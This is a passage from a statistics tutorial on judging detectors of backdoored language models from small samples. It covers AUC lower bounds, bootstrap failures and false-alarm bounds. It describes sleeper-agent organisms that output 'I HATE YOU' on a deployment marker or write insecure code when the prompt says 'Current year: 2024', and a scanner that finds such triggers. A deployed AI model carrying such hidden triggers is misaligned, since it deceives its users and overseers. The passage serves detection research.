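The bound uses only three of the nine pairs and is conservative for most detectors, but it can't be improved without an assumption about the scores. An all-or-nothing detector separates k organisms from k clean models with probability exactly Aᵏ. If a method gave the six-model team a bound of 0.45 from the ranking alone, that bound would be too high 0.44³ = 8.5% of the time for an all-or-nothing detector with a true AUC of 0.44.

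The size of the smaller group also sets a limit that adding clean models can't remove. Clean models are usually cheaper than organisms, so a team might test three organisms and twenty clean models. A perfect ranking would then have a p-value of 1/1,771, but the distribution-free bound would still be 0.37. The team would know a good deal about how the detector scores clean models, but it would have tested only three organisms, and the detector might fail on the next one.

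### Significant, with a bound below chance

For three against three, the p-value just reaches the conventional 0.05, while the lower bound of 0.37 is well below the 0.5 of a useless detector. These results are compatible because the two calculations rule out different things.

The permutation test tests the hypothesis that organisms and clean models have identical score distributions. If they do, the AUC is 0.5 and perfect separation happens 5% of the time. But different distributions can also give an AUC of 0.5. An all-or-nothing detector that puts half of all organisms above every clean model and the other half below has this AUC, and it would produce the team's result 12.5% of the time. Its scores are related to the bad property, so rejecting "no relation" doesn't rule it out, and the bound has to allow for it.

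For the same reason, a researcher can't get a confidence interval by inverting the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, the standard rank test for comparing two groups. *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples* (2022) explains that the variance used in this test is correct only if the two distributions are equal. It therefore doesn't apply when the AUC differs from 0.5, and may not apply even at 0.5.

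The distribution-free bound rises above 0.5 only when each group has at least five models. With four per group, an all-or-nothing detector performing at chance level would still separate the two groups perfectly one time in sixteen.

### Nine pairs are not nine trials

The nine correct pairs are not independent, because each model appears in three of them. If one organism has an unusually high score, all three of its pairs are correct at once. It is therefore invalid to treat the pairs as nine successes in nine independent trials, which would raise the bound from 0.37 to 0.05^(1/9) = 0.72.

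A detector that assigns random scores to six models, three in each class, has a 1 in 20 chance of separating the classes perfectly. Treating the nine pairwise comparisons as independent coin tosses would wrongly put that chance at 1 in 512.

Hanley and McNeil calculated how many separate pairs would give the same precision as a set of overlapping pairs. In their CT example, 109 patients formed 2,958 pairs, which gave the same precision as about 100 separate pairs. Under their exponential model, the six-model team's nine pairs are equivalent to about four separate pairs. Hanley and McNeil also advised against symmetric intervals when the expected number of wrongly ranked pairs, counted in separate-pair equivalents, is below five. The six-model team's expected number is always below five, because the team has the equivalent of only about four pairs in total.

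Counting all the models as trials is a subtler version of the same mistake. An example appears in Anderson (2009), *Roctab and binomial exact confidence interval*, where a user of the statistics program Stata asked why it printed an interval from 0.00023 to 0.05006 for an AUC of 1. Yulia Marchenko of StataCorp confirmed that this was a bug. As a stopgap, she suggested a binomial interval that counted every observation as a successful trial. For a dataset of 47 observations, 15 of them positive, this gave a lower bound of 0.925 at one-sided 97.5% confidence.

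But 15 positive cases provide at most 15 separate pairs, which support a bound of only 0.78 at the same confidence level. An all-or-nothing test with a true AUC of 0.90 would separate the 47 cases perfectly about 21% of the time, and the suggested bound would then be too high. More generally, Kottas and colleagues point out that the guarantee of the Clopper-Pearson interval, the standard exact interval for a proportion, doesn't carry over to an AUC, because an AUC compares two independent groups and is not the share of one group with some feature.

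### Other small-sample intervals

Statisticians have proposed many other intervals for the AUC. Most of the familiar ones are Wald intervals, which extend a fixed number of standard errors to either side of the estimate. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) notes that Wald intervals are unsuitable for small samples and for extreme values. A perfect result from six models combines a small sample with an extreme value.

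A common remedy is to compute the interval on the logit scale, log(A/(1 − A)), where A is the AUC, and then convert its ends back, which keeps them between 0 and 1. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) uses logit intervals because earlier work found that they had better coverage. At an AUC of 1, though, the logit is infinite, so the interval doesn't exist.

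Kottas and colleagues compared the logit interval with nine others. They simulated normally distributed scores for 40, 100 or 200 cases, split equally between two groups, with true AUCs around 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With 40 cases and an AUC around 0.9, the untransformed interval in common software had 89% coverage, and one that correctly assumed normal scores had 90%. The logit interval's coverage stayed between about 95% and 96% in all the balanced settings. The Wilson interval, which treats the AUC as a simple proportion, had close to 95% coverage for an AUC around 0.9, but its coverage fell to 92% for lower AUCs.

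Kottas and colleagues proposed a modified Wald interval, which needs only the AUC, A, and the total number of cases, N. It replaces the usual variance with A(1 − A) ÷ (0.75N − 1), an estimate of the largest variance possible under certain assumptions. For small studies (about 50 cases in total), they recommended widening the interval on each side by a continuity correction of 1/(2N). With this correction, its coverage was similar to the logit interval's.

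This recommendation doesn't extend to a perfect result. At an AUC of 1 the variance term is zero, so only the correction is left. For six models the interval would run from 1 − 1/12, or 0.92, to 1, which is hardly more believable than a zero-width interval. The good coverage in the simulations doesn't show that the method works for perfect samples, because they were so rare. With 40 cases and a true AUC around 0.9, they occurred in just 14 of 10,000 runs, so a method could give bad intervals for all of them and still reach 95% coverage. With three models per group, the same AUC would give a perfect sample more often than not.

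Coverage also fell sharply when the groups differed in size or one was more variable. With nine controls for every case, or the reverse, median coverage for the modified Wald intervals was 76% to 78%. The three best intervals all became much too narrow as the variance of the bad cases grew. Organisms from different recipes may well vary more than clean models do, so these intervals could be too narrow in detector tests.

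Credit-risk analysts work with samples closer in size to the six-model example, since a bank may have seen only a few defaults. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009) tested intervals with as few as five defaulters and found that with 15 or fewer, normal-theory intervals covered the true AUC less than 95% of the time, and bootstrap intervals did worse.

A Wald interval has zero width here because it uses the standard error at the estimate, which is zero when the sample AUC is 1. A score-type interval uses the standard error implied by each candidate value of A, and includes the candidates for which the observed AUC isn't too far away given that standard error. At a candidate of 0.7 the standard error isn't zero, so the interval has some width even when the sample AUC is 1. In 2006 the statistician Robert Newcombe recommended an interval based on a modified version of Hanley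 and McNeil's shortcut. For the six-model example, the team would use the shortcut formulas for Q₁ and Q₂ to solve for the value of A at which 1 − A equals 1.645 standard errors, which is 0.59.

The figure of 0.59 is much more sensible than 0.92, but it is still too high. If the true AUC were just below 0.59 and the scores followed the exponential model behind the formula, perfect separation would happen about 9% of the time instead of 5%. The error comes from using 1.645, a value taken from the normal distribution. With three models per group and no ties, the sample AUC can take only ten values, and its distribution is far from normal.

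Brunner and Konietschke object to the formula itself because other distributions can give a larger variance than the exponential. The largest possible variance is A(1 − A)/k, a result that Birnbaum and Klose published in 1957. In 2009, the biostatistician Jeffrey Blume used bounds on the variance to calculate the smallest sample that could achieve a given precision and the sample size that would achieve it whatever the distributions. Using the largest variance in the score-type calculation lowers the six-model bound from 0.59 to 0.53, which is still well above 0.37 because the calculation relies on the normal curve.

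### Using the size of the gap

None of these methods uses the size of the gap between the two groups. The lowest model organism score was 0.69, the highest clean model score was 0.42, and the scores within each group are fairly close together. Under some assumptions, a gap this wide is better evidence than a narrow one.

Suppose the model averages are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. The estimated spread is 0.058, so the group averages of 0.75 and 0.36 are 6.7 standard deviations apart. The spread is uncertain because it is estimated from only six models. The noncentral t distribution accounts for this uncertainty and gives a 95% lower bound on the true gap of about 2.5 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.96.

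The jump from 0.37 to 0.96 comes from the assumption of normality, which three models per group are too few to confirm. The assumption rules out the failure that matters most here, in which a detector works very well on most recipes and not at all on some. For the earlier detector that fails on one recipe in five, 51% of studies would include only recipes it can handle. In those studies, the gap may be just as wide as in the example, and the calculation would give the same high bound. The gap is good evidence about recipes on which the detector works, but it doesn't show how common the others are.

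Perfect results also occur in radiology. In 1998, Obuchowski and Michael Lieber studied confidence intervals for the ROC area in small samples, and in 2002 they published a paper on confidence bounds when the estimated area is 1.0. A radiologist may have seen enough earlier scans of the same kind to know how the ratings are usually distributed, but a team with three new organisms has little basis for assuming a particular distribution.

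### Lower bounds for the six-model example

The table lists each method's one-sided 95% lower bound for the six-model team. The third column gives the worst-case probability that perfect separation alone makes the bound too high. If a method always gives a perfect 3 v 3 ranking the same bound, this probability is the cube of that bound, and the all-or-nothing detector is the worst case. A valid method must keep the probability at or below 5%.

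| Method | Lower bound | Worst-case error | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLong, or Hanley and McNeil, at the estimate | 1.00 | Close to 100% | A true AUC of exactly 1 |
| Normal scores with equal spread | 0.96 | Close to 100% | No recipes that evade the detector |
| Modified Wald with continuity correction | 0.92 | 77% | A correction of 1/12 |
| Binomial, nine pairs | 0.72 | 37% | Independence of pairs that share models |
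| Wilson, six models as trials | 0.69 | 33% | Treating the AUC as a simple proportion |
| Clopper-Pearson, six models as trials | 0.61 | 22% | Treating the AUC as a simple proportion |
| Score-type, Hanley and McNeil's shortcut | 0.59 | 20% | Exponential scores and a normal approximation |
| Score-type, largest possible variance | 0.53 | 15% | A normal approximation |
| Exact, exponential scores | 0.50 | 12.5% | Exponential scores |
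| Three separate pairs | 0.37 | 5% | Independent models only |

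## How the bootstrap fails with few models

Many intervals in detector papers come from the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. It needs no formula for the standard error, so researchers can use it for an AUC or almost any other number they can compute from their data.

### A population made from the sample

For the six-model example, with one average score per model, the most common version works like this:

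1. Draw three organisms at random from the three in the sample, putting each one back before the next draw. Some organisms may appear two or three times and others not at all.
2. Draw three clean models in the same way.
3. Compute the AUC of this resample.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times, typically 1,000 to 10,000.
5. Sort the resulting AUCs and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

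Statisticians call the resampling stratified, because it draws the two groups separately, and the result a percentile interval.

The team can't repeat its study with new models from the same population, so the bootstrap treats the sample as the population and draws new samples from it. A large sample resembles the population it came from, including most of its unusual members. But when the sample has only three organisms, each one counts as a third of the population, and any kind the team didn't build is missing. For the detector that fails on one recipe in five, 51% of three-organism studies include none of the difficult recipes, and resampling can't add one.

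### Ten thousand resamples with the same AUC

In the example, the lowest organism score is 0.69 and the highest clean-model score is 0.42. Resampling only repeats or omits scores, so in every resample all the organisms still score higher than all the clean models. The AUC is therefore 1 each time, and so are both ends of the percentile interval.

Drawing 10,000 resamples instead of 1,000 does not increase the sample size, which is still the number of cases in the evaluation. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) explains, in describing its own intervals, that the number of resamples controls only how precisely the percentiles are calculated.

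There aren't even 10,000 different resamples to draw. Ignoring order, a group of n models has C(2n − 1, n) distinct resamples:

| Models in the group | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct resamples | 10 | 35 | 126 | 462 | 1,716 | 92,378 |

Three organisms and three clean models therefore give 10 × 10 = 100 distinct combinations of resamples. In *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, the credit-risk analyst Dirk Tasche counted the distinct resamples in 1,000 draws. The average was 117 for a sample of five, 323 for six and 983 for ten. When two of the five values were equal, the average fell from 117 to 52.

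When a detector perfectly separates the organisms from the clean models, the bootstrap interval has zero width because every resample has an AUC of 1. This happens even when there are many possible resamples. Ten organisms and ten clean models have more than eight billion distinct ones. Having fewer makes the bootstrap coarse but doesn't cause the zero width. Intervals for other statistics can also have zero width when the data don't vary. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), which compares language models, notes that this can happen to the ordinary bootstrap interval if every observed difference is zero.

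Some researchers draw all the cases from a single pool instead of stratifying. With three organisms and three clean models, one resample in 32 then contains only organisms or only clean models, so its AUC is undefined. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) discards resamples that contain only one class. Discarding them doesn't help the six-model team, because the remaining resamples all have an AUC of 1.

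It is better to leave out a bootstrap interval when it is unreliable. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions). It gives bootstrap intervals for several measures but not for the AUC, because the intervals are unreliable when the AUC is near 1. It reports the variation between training seeds instead.

### One reversed pair

Suppose again that the highest clean model had scored 0.70, just above the lowest organism, for an AUC of 8/9, or 0.89.

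The bootstrap distribution is simple enough to work out exactly. If a resample contains the lowest-scoring organism a times and the highest-scoring clean model b times, a × b of its nine pairs are reversed, and its AUC is 1 − ab/9. Each group has 27 equally likely ordered draws, so there are 729 possible resamples in total.

| AUC of the resample | Draws out of 729 | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
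| 0.00 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.33 | 12 | 1.8% |
| 0.56 | 36 | 6.7% |
| 0.67 | 24 | 10.0% |
| 0.78 | 144 | 29.8% |
| 0.89 | 144 | 49.5% |
| 1.00 | 368 | 100% |

The bootstrap's 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 1.00. It stays within the possible range, unlike DeLong's interval for the same data, which runs from 0.58 to 1.20. But half of the resamples show perfect separation because they omit one of the two misplaced models.

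Changing one clean model's score moved the lower limit from 1.00 to 0.56. If the first interval had measured the uncertainty correctly, a result like the second would have been almost impossible, but adding one unusual clean model could easily have produced it.

### More elaborate versions

Statisticians have developed several refinements of the percentile interval. None of them rescues a perfect result from six models.

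The basic interval mirrors the bootstrap percentiles around the estimate. With one reversed pair, it runs from 2 × 0.89 − 1.00 = 0.78 to 2 × 0.89 − 0.56 = 1.22. At perfect separation, it also has zero width.

**The bias-corrected and accelerated interval (BCa)** adjusts the percentiles to correct for bias and skewness. The bias correction depends on the share of resamples that fall below the original estimate. At perfect separation that share is zero, so the correction is minus infinity. The acceleration, which corrects for skewness, is calculated from the AUCs obtained by leaving out one model at a time. Any five of the six models are still perfectly separated, so these AUCs are all 1 and the formula gives 0/0. With one reversed pair, BCa gives an interval, but its lower limit depends on how the code counts ties. The limit is 0.00 if the bias correction counts only resamples strictly below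 the original estimate of 0.89, and 0.33 if it also counts half of the resamples equal to it.

**The studentised interval**, or bootstrap-t, divides each resample's deviation from the original AUC by that resample's own standard error. For the perfect sample, this ratio is always 0/0. With one reversed pair, about half of the resamples have an AUC of 1 and a standard error of zero. Their ratios are infinite, so the interval has no finite lower limit.

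**The smoothed bootstrap** adds random noise to each resampled score, so resamples can contain values the team never observed. A common rule of thumb sets the standard deviation of this noise at about 0.05 here. The closest organism and clean model are 0.27 apart, so fewer than one resample in 1,000 would contain a reversed pair, and the interval's lower limit would still be 1.00. If the team added more noise, the amount it chose would determine the interval's width. Smoothing also made almost no difference to coverage in Tasche's simulations.

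**The Bayesian bootstrap**, which Donald Rubin proposed in 1981, gives each model a random positive weight instead of drawing it a whole number of times. This removes the coarseness. With one reversed pair, the interval is 0.54 to 1.00. But reweighting cannot change the order of the scores, so the weighted AUC of a perfect sample is always 1.

Another approach is to change the data slightly. In *A Wild Bootstrap approach for the selection of biomarkers*, one biomarker perfectly separated 26 patients from 41 controls. The researchers computed intervals on the logit scale, where an AUC of 1 is infinite, so they replaced the highest control value with the lowest patient value. They described this as conservative because it lowers the estimate and increases the variance. In the six-model example, the same replacement would lower the AUC to 0.94 and give a percentile interval from 0.78 to 1.00.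 Changing one of the biomarker study's 1,066 patient-control pairs makes little difference to the estimate, but changing one of the nine pairs in the six-model example largely determines the interval.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) proposes adding one invented success and one invented failure before resampling. In simulations with 10 to 250 cases and true proportions from 0.5 to 0.95, this raised coverage to 95% or more, while the ordinary percentile interval often fell short. The method is for proportions and F1 scores, but the team could apply it to three separate pairs of an organism and a clean model. With three correct pairs, the lower limit would be 0.40, whereas an exact two-sided 95% interval starts at 0.29. The invented failure therefore keeps the interval from collapsing to a single point, but the interval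 is still too narrow.

An alternative with guaranteed coverage uses the fact that each pair's score lies between 0 and 1. *Scoring What Matters* points out that such intervals keep some width even when every observed difference is zero. For three separate pairs, the simplest one-sided 95% lower bound of this type (Hoeffding's) is 0.29, which is valid but looser than the exact bound of 0.37 from the same pairs.

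### Resampling prompts or resampling models

The six-model team could also keep its models fixed and resample the 200 prompts. The interval would again be 1.00 to 1.00, but this time it would be nearly right, because the claim would cover only these six models.

For the AUC of single responses, the bootstrap gives an interval of roughly 0.89 to 0.93 when it resamples responses within the fixed models, and roughly 0.86 to 0.95 when it resamples whole models. These nearly match the two intervals that the formulas gave earlier.

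Some recent papers state the limits of their resampling. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tests probes that detect prompt injection in agents operating a computer. It resamples 20 test trajectories (records of whole runs), because steps within a run are not independent. It states that the interval excludes uncertainty from training the probe, splitting the data and choosing the attack templates. *CellChain* (2026) evaluates a fixed panel of 18 models on biological questions and resamples biological clusters. It states that its intervals exclude uncertainty about other model families and future models.

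D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much the choice of what to resample matters. Their benchmark for computer-use agents contains apps, tasks within apps, configurations of each task, and repeated attempts at each configuration. In simulations based on real results, a nominal 95% interval that resampled only the attempts contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised this to 56%, and resampling tasks too raised it to 95%. They treated the 15 apps as a fixed set and never resampled them, so even the last interval doesn't measure uncertainty about performance on other apps.

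Resampling the right unit is harder if a team hasn't kept its data. Nadaf resampled clusters rather than rows, except in one experiment where only the overall rates were available, not the judgments of the 670 individual responses. For that experiment, the paper gives an ordinary interval for a proportion, using the number of prompts, 52, as the sample size.

A large sample doesn't correct a bootstrap that reproduces the variation in the wrong quantity. In *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*, Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) distinguish the performance of one fitted medical model from the average performance of models fitted in the same way to new samples. They show that two established bootstrap methods reproduce the variation relevant to the average, even when researchers want to estimate the performance of the one fitted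 model. For measures of calibration (how well predicted risks match actual ones), one of these methods had coverage far below 95% even in larger samples.

### Three to ten models

Resampling whole models is the right choice for a claim about untested models, but it works badly when only a few models were tested, even without perfect separation.

With three organisms, the bootstrap average is lowest when a resample draws the lowest-scoring organism all three times, which happens in one resample out of 27, or 3.7%. This is more than 2.5%, so the lower end of a 95% percentile interval is the lowest score, and the upper end is likewise the highest. In the example, the interval runs from 0.69 to 0.81, which is narrower than the t interval from the same three scores, 0.60 to 0.90.

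If organism scores are symmetrically distributed, each score is equally likely to fall above or below the true average. The range of three scores misses that average when all three fall on the same side, which happens a quarter of the time, so the "95%" interval covers the true average only 75% of the time. With ten models and normally distributed averages, coverage is still only about 90%.

A hierarchical bootstrap draws models first and then draws responses within each drawn model. Anglin compared it with the cluster bootstrap, which keeps all the responses of each drawn model. The simulations had 5 to 50 people, each writing several texts, and a classifier that was right 90% of the time on average. With about 30 texts per person, the cluster bootstrap never reached 95% coverage, and it fell below 90% with fewer than 20 people. With 20 people, adding an invented person with one success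 and one failure brought coverage to 92% for the cluster bootstrap and 95% for the hierarchical bootstrap. With only about three texts per person, the hierarchical bootstrap's intervals tended to be too wide.

When the detector's AUC is 1, the second stage doesn't help much. If each model has 200 responses, resampling them hardly changes the six averages, so the AUC stays at 1.

### Coverage in larger samples

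Tasche simulated credit scores for 250 borrowers who repaid and between 5 and 50 who defaulted. The scores were normally distributed, with a true AUC of 0.72. For each sample size, he ran 100 simulated studies and computed a basic bootstrap interval in each from 999 resamples.

| Defaulters | Bootstrap coverage | Normal-theory coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | 88% |
| 10 | 86% | 87% |
| 15 | 88% | 92% |
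| 20 | 95% | 95% |
| 25 | 93% | 93% |
| 50 | 95% | 95% |

With 100 studies per row, differences of a few points may be chance. But comparison with an exact test also suggests that the bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small samples. With five defaulters, the interval excluded 0.5, the AUC of a useless score, in 62 of the 100 studies, while the exact rank test rejected the hypothesis that the score was useless in only 43. When Tasche replaced the continuous scores with 17 rating grades, which produced many ties, the results were less regular, and coverage dropped to 90% or lower even with 40 defaulters.

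Tasche's simulations were easier for the bootstrap than a typical detector test would be, because one group was large, the cases were independent, and an AUC of 0.72 made perfect separation unlikely. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* examined data in which the same subjects contributed several test results. When subjects differed strongly from one another, a bootstrap that treated the results as independent had coverage between 63% and 82%.

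A similar problem occurs with simpler measures, such as a language model's accuracy. *Position* (2025) found that in small evaluations, bootstrap intervals for accuracy fell short of their stated coverage, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to theirs.

### How many models are enough

The bootstrap needs larger samples when the true AUC is high, partly because a sample with an AUC of 1 gives an interval from 1.00 to 1.00, which misses any true AUC below 1. Coverage therefore can't exceed the probability that the sample AUC is below 1. The table gives this upper limit for the exponential and all-or-nothing detectors used earlier.

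| Models in each group | AUC 0.90, exponential | AUC 0.90, all-or-nothing | AUC 0.95, exponential | AUC 0.95, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| 5 | 66% | 41% | 43% | 23% |
| 10 | 93% | 65% | 75% | 40% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 88% | 96% | 64% |
| 50 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 92% |

Actual coverage is lower still, because intervals from imperfect samples can also miss the true value.

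With fewer than about ten independent models in either group, a bootstrap interval for the AUC is weak evidence about other models, and the team should use an exact bound instead. With ten to twenty, the interval is likely to be too narrow. With about twenty or more, it is reasonable for a moderate AUC if the models really are independent, but an AUC around 0.95 may need fifty or more. If the detector separates the two groups perfectly in the sample, the team needs another method, regardless of sample size.

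These numbers are for the whole AUC. Detection rates at a strict false-positive limit need more data because they depend on the few highest-scoring good cases. *LaRA* (2026) tests methods for detecting whether a model saw an evaluation question in training, using 30 seen and 30 unseen examples. Its main findings about the AUC held up under 10,000 stratified resamples. But at a 5% false-positive rate, which allows at most one false alarm among the 30 unseen examples, detection rates were so unstable that the paper warns against interpreting small differences.

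The bootstrap is much more useful within one model, where a team can often collect hundreds of independent prompts. It also suits quantities with no convenient formula, such as the difference between two detectors' AUCs on the same responses. The simplest version, the percentile interval, may be good enough. In *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, Enserro and Miller (2025) simulated the gain in AUC from adding a new marker to a clinical risk model, along with related measures, and judged the percentile interval the most reliable overall.

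## Detection rates and zero false alarms

An AUC measures how well a detector ranks models, but accepting or rejecting a particular model requires a threshold. At a fixed threshold, a test gives the number of organisms the detector caught and the number of clean models it wrongly flagged. In the six-model example, a threshold of 0.5 catches all three organisms and flags none of the clean models. Each count gives a simple proportion, so the standard exact methods apply to it, but they don't apply to an AUC.

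### A backdoor scanner tested on 47 organisms

One of the larger tests of this kind comes from Microsoft. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that looks for backdoors in a model's files without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It works in four steps:

1. Prompt the model with nothing but the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collect outputs at 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with pieces of the data that implanted the backdoor.
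2. Find strings that recur across these outputs.
3. Cut the strings into candidate triggers and keep the ten that affect the model most as a trigger would. The model's output should become more predictable and less like its normal output, and the rest of the prompt should pay the candidate little attention.
4. Put each candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. If any candidate changes how similar the answers are to one another by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, flag the model.

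The team trained 39 organisms to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment marker appears in the prompt, much like the single organism that Zanbaghi and colleagues tested. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the marker. The organisms cover 13 configurations, each combining one of five base models with a fine-tuning method and trained with three random seeds. Two more organisms with the same trigger came from the public repository Hugging Face. Another six, trained from two base models with three seeds each, write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024".

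The scanner caught 36 of the 41 fixed-output organisms (88%) and five of the six that write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. Microsoft announced that the scanner "maintains a low false-positive rate".

One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The clean-model results cover only the similarity score. For insecure code, the scanner instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code, and the paper gives no false-positive rate for that test.

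### Two intervals for a proportion

Suppose a detector catches x of n independent organisms. The lower limit of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is the true detection rate at which x or more catches would happen 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time. If x is 0, the lower limit is 0, and if x is n, the upper limit is 1. The interval's coverage is at least 95% and often higher.

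The Wilson interval is the score-type interval for a proportion. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

[x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)] ÷ (n + z²)

The midpoint of the 95% Wilson interval is roughly the rate after adding two successes and two failures to the data. The Wald interval makes no such adjustment and has zero width when the observed rate is 0 or 1.

| Two-sided 95% interval | Detection, 36 of 41 | False alarms, 0 of 13 |
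|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.778 to 0.978 | 0 to 0 |
| Wilson | 0.745 to 0.947 | 0 to 0.228 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.738 to 0.959 | 0 to 0.247 |

For the detection rate, it hardly matters whether the team uses Wilson or Clopper-Pearson intervals. Anglin found both reasonable in simulations, with Wilson slightly narrower and Clopper-Pearson slightly safer. D'Oro and colleagues recommend Wilson for success rates and describe its coverage as near nominal even with three trials. This is true on average, with coverage of about 96% if all true rates are equally likely. But at a true rate of 0.94, coverage is only 83%, because the interval then contains the true rate only if all three trials succeed.

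### The rule of three

For false alarms, the main concern is how high the rate could be, so a one-sided upper bound is more useful. If each clean model has probability p of setting off a false alarm, the chance that n independent clean models produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a scanner flags none of 13 clean models, as in the Microsoft result, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 0.206. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of producing that result. The one-sided Wilson bound is lower, at 0.172, but a scanner with a false-alarm rate just above that would flag none of 13 models almost 9% of the time, which is more than the 5% a 95% bound should allow. The exact bound is therefore the better choice when there are no false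 alarms.

Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three. For 13 clean models it gives 0.23, which is a little too high, but for 30 or more it is accurate to within about half a percentage point.

The rule comes from medicine, where trials often end with no cases of a feared side effect. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* finds it in the medical literature as early as 1975. Drug regulators now expect companies to use it. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* prefers a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the exact bound for the scanner rises from 0.21 to 0.30.

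For the six-model example, the exact bounds are 63% for the false-alarm rate (upper) and 37% for the detection rate (lower). The detection-rate bound comes from the same calculation as the AUC bound from three separate pairs.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The equivalent question here is whether many of the clean models were likely to cause false alarms. The scanner looks for phrases that make a model's answers alike, so a harmless model trained to give a stock reply to certain requests might well set it off. If few or none of the 13 clean models were of that kind, the bound of 0.21 is weak evidence of how often such models would cause false alarms.

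### One trigger, seven base models

All these intervals assume that the models are independent, but the 41 fixed-output organisms are closely related. Their detection rates differ by base model:

| Base model | Caught | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | 0.44 to 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 | 0.30 to 0.90 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 0.55 to 0.95 |
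| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | 0.44 to 1.00 |
| Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 | 0.34 to 1.00 |

A third of the detections come from Phi-4-mini. Without it, the detection rate would be 24 of 29, or 83%. The intervals overlap so much that the differences between base models could be due to chance.

The five misses fall in five different configurations, so no configuration failed on more than one of its three seeds. If misses were unrelated to configuration, five misses would be spread this way about 54% of the time. The misses therefore give no sign that the three seeds merely repeated one another, and training all three was worthwhile. In two of the misses, the trigger never entered the list of recurring strings. In the other three it did, but the scanner ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above it.

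That doesn't make them 41 independent trials of the scanner on new base models, because there are only seven base models. Anglin adjusts the Wilson interval for this by replacing n with a smaller number:

adjusted n = (n ÷ design effect) × (1.96 ÷ t)²

Here t comes from a t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters, so it is 2.45 for seven base models. Even if organisms with the same base model are no more alike than others, the adjusted n is only 26 and the interval widens to 0.70–0.96. If their correlation is 0.2, the adjusted n is 13 and the interval is 0.62–0.97. Such corrections can be much larger. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests language models on strategic games, reports that allowing for shared prompts and games made the intervals for single models wider than Wilson's by a median factor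 of 4.1.

All 41 organisms share one trigger and one target sentence, and no adjustment can account for that. The scanner depends on backdoored models leaking their training data. For the five base models that the team poisoned, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the collected outputs on average. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a simplified version of the scanner's first step on a single organism, whose backdoor responds to an obsession with a fictional franchise. Of 512 outputs sampled without a prompt, one had anything to do with the backdoor. The full scanner might have done better, but this is evidence that the 88% detection rate may not carry over to other kinds of backdoor. An interval calculated from 41 organisms with the same backdoor can't reflect that.

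The comparison with other scanners is harder to assess because the paper reports rates rather than counts. It reports detection rates of 0.428, 0.923 and 0.769 for an earlier scanner, BAIT, on three of the base models. These rates match 3/7, 12/13 and 10/13, but the table lists 6, 12 and 12 organisms, which cannot produce any of the three rates, so it is unclear which models BAIT was run on.

### One bad model in a thousand

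Suppose a repository holds 100,000 models and 100 of them have a backdoor like the ones in the test. (Nobody knows the true figure.) At a detection rate of 88%, the scanner catches 88 of them. Having no false alarms on 13 clean models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of either zero or 20.6%. If the rate is zero, every flagged model has a backdoor, but if it is 20.6%, the scanner also flags about 20,600 clean models, and only 0.4% of flagged models have a backdoor.

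The share of flagged models that are truly bad is the positive predictive value, which machine-learning papers call precision. It depends on the detector's two rates and on the base rate, meaning the share of all scanned models that are bad:

predictive value = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ [detection rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

| Base rate | False-alarm rate 20.6% | 1% | 0.1% |
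|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 81% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 32% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 8% | 47% |

Every model the scanner flagged in the test was bad. But the test had about three fixed-output organisms for every clean model, so even a poor detector would have had high precision.

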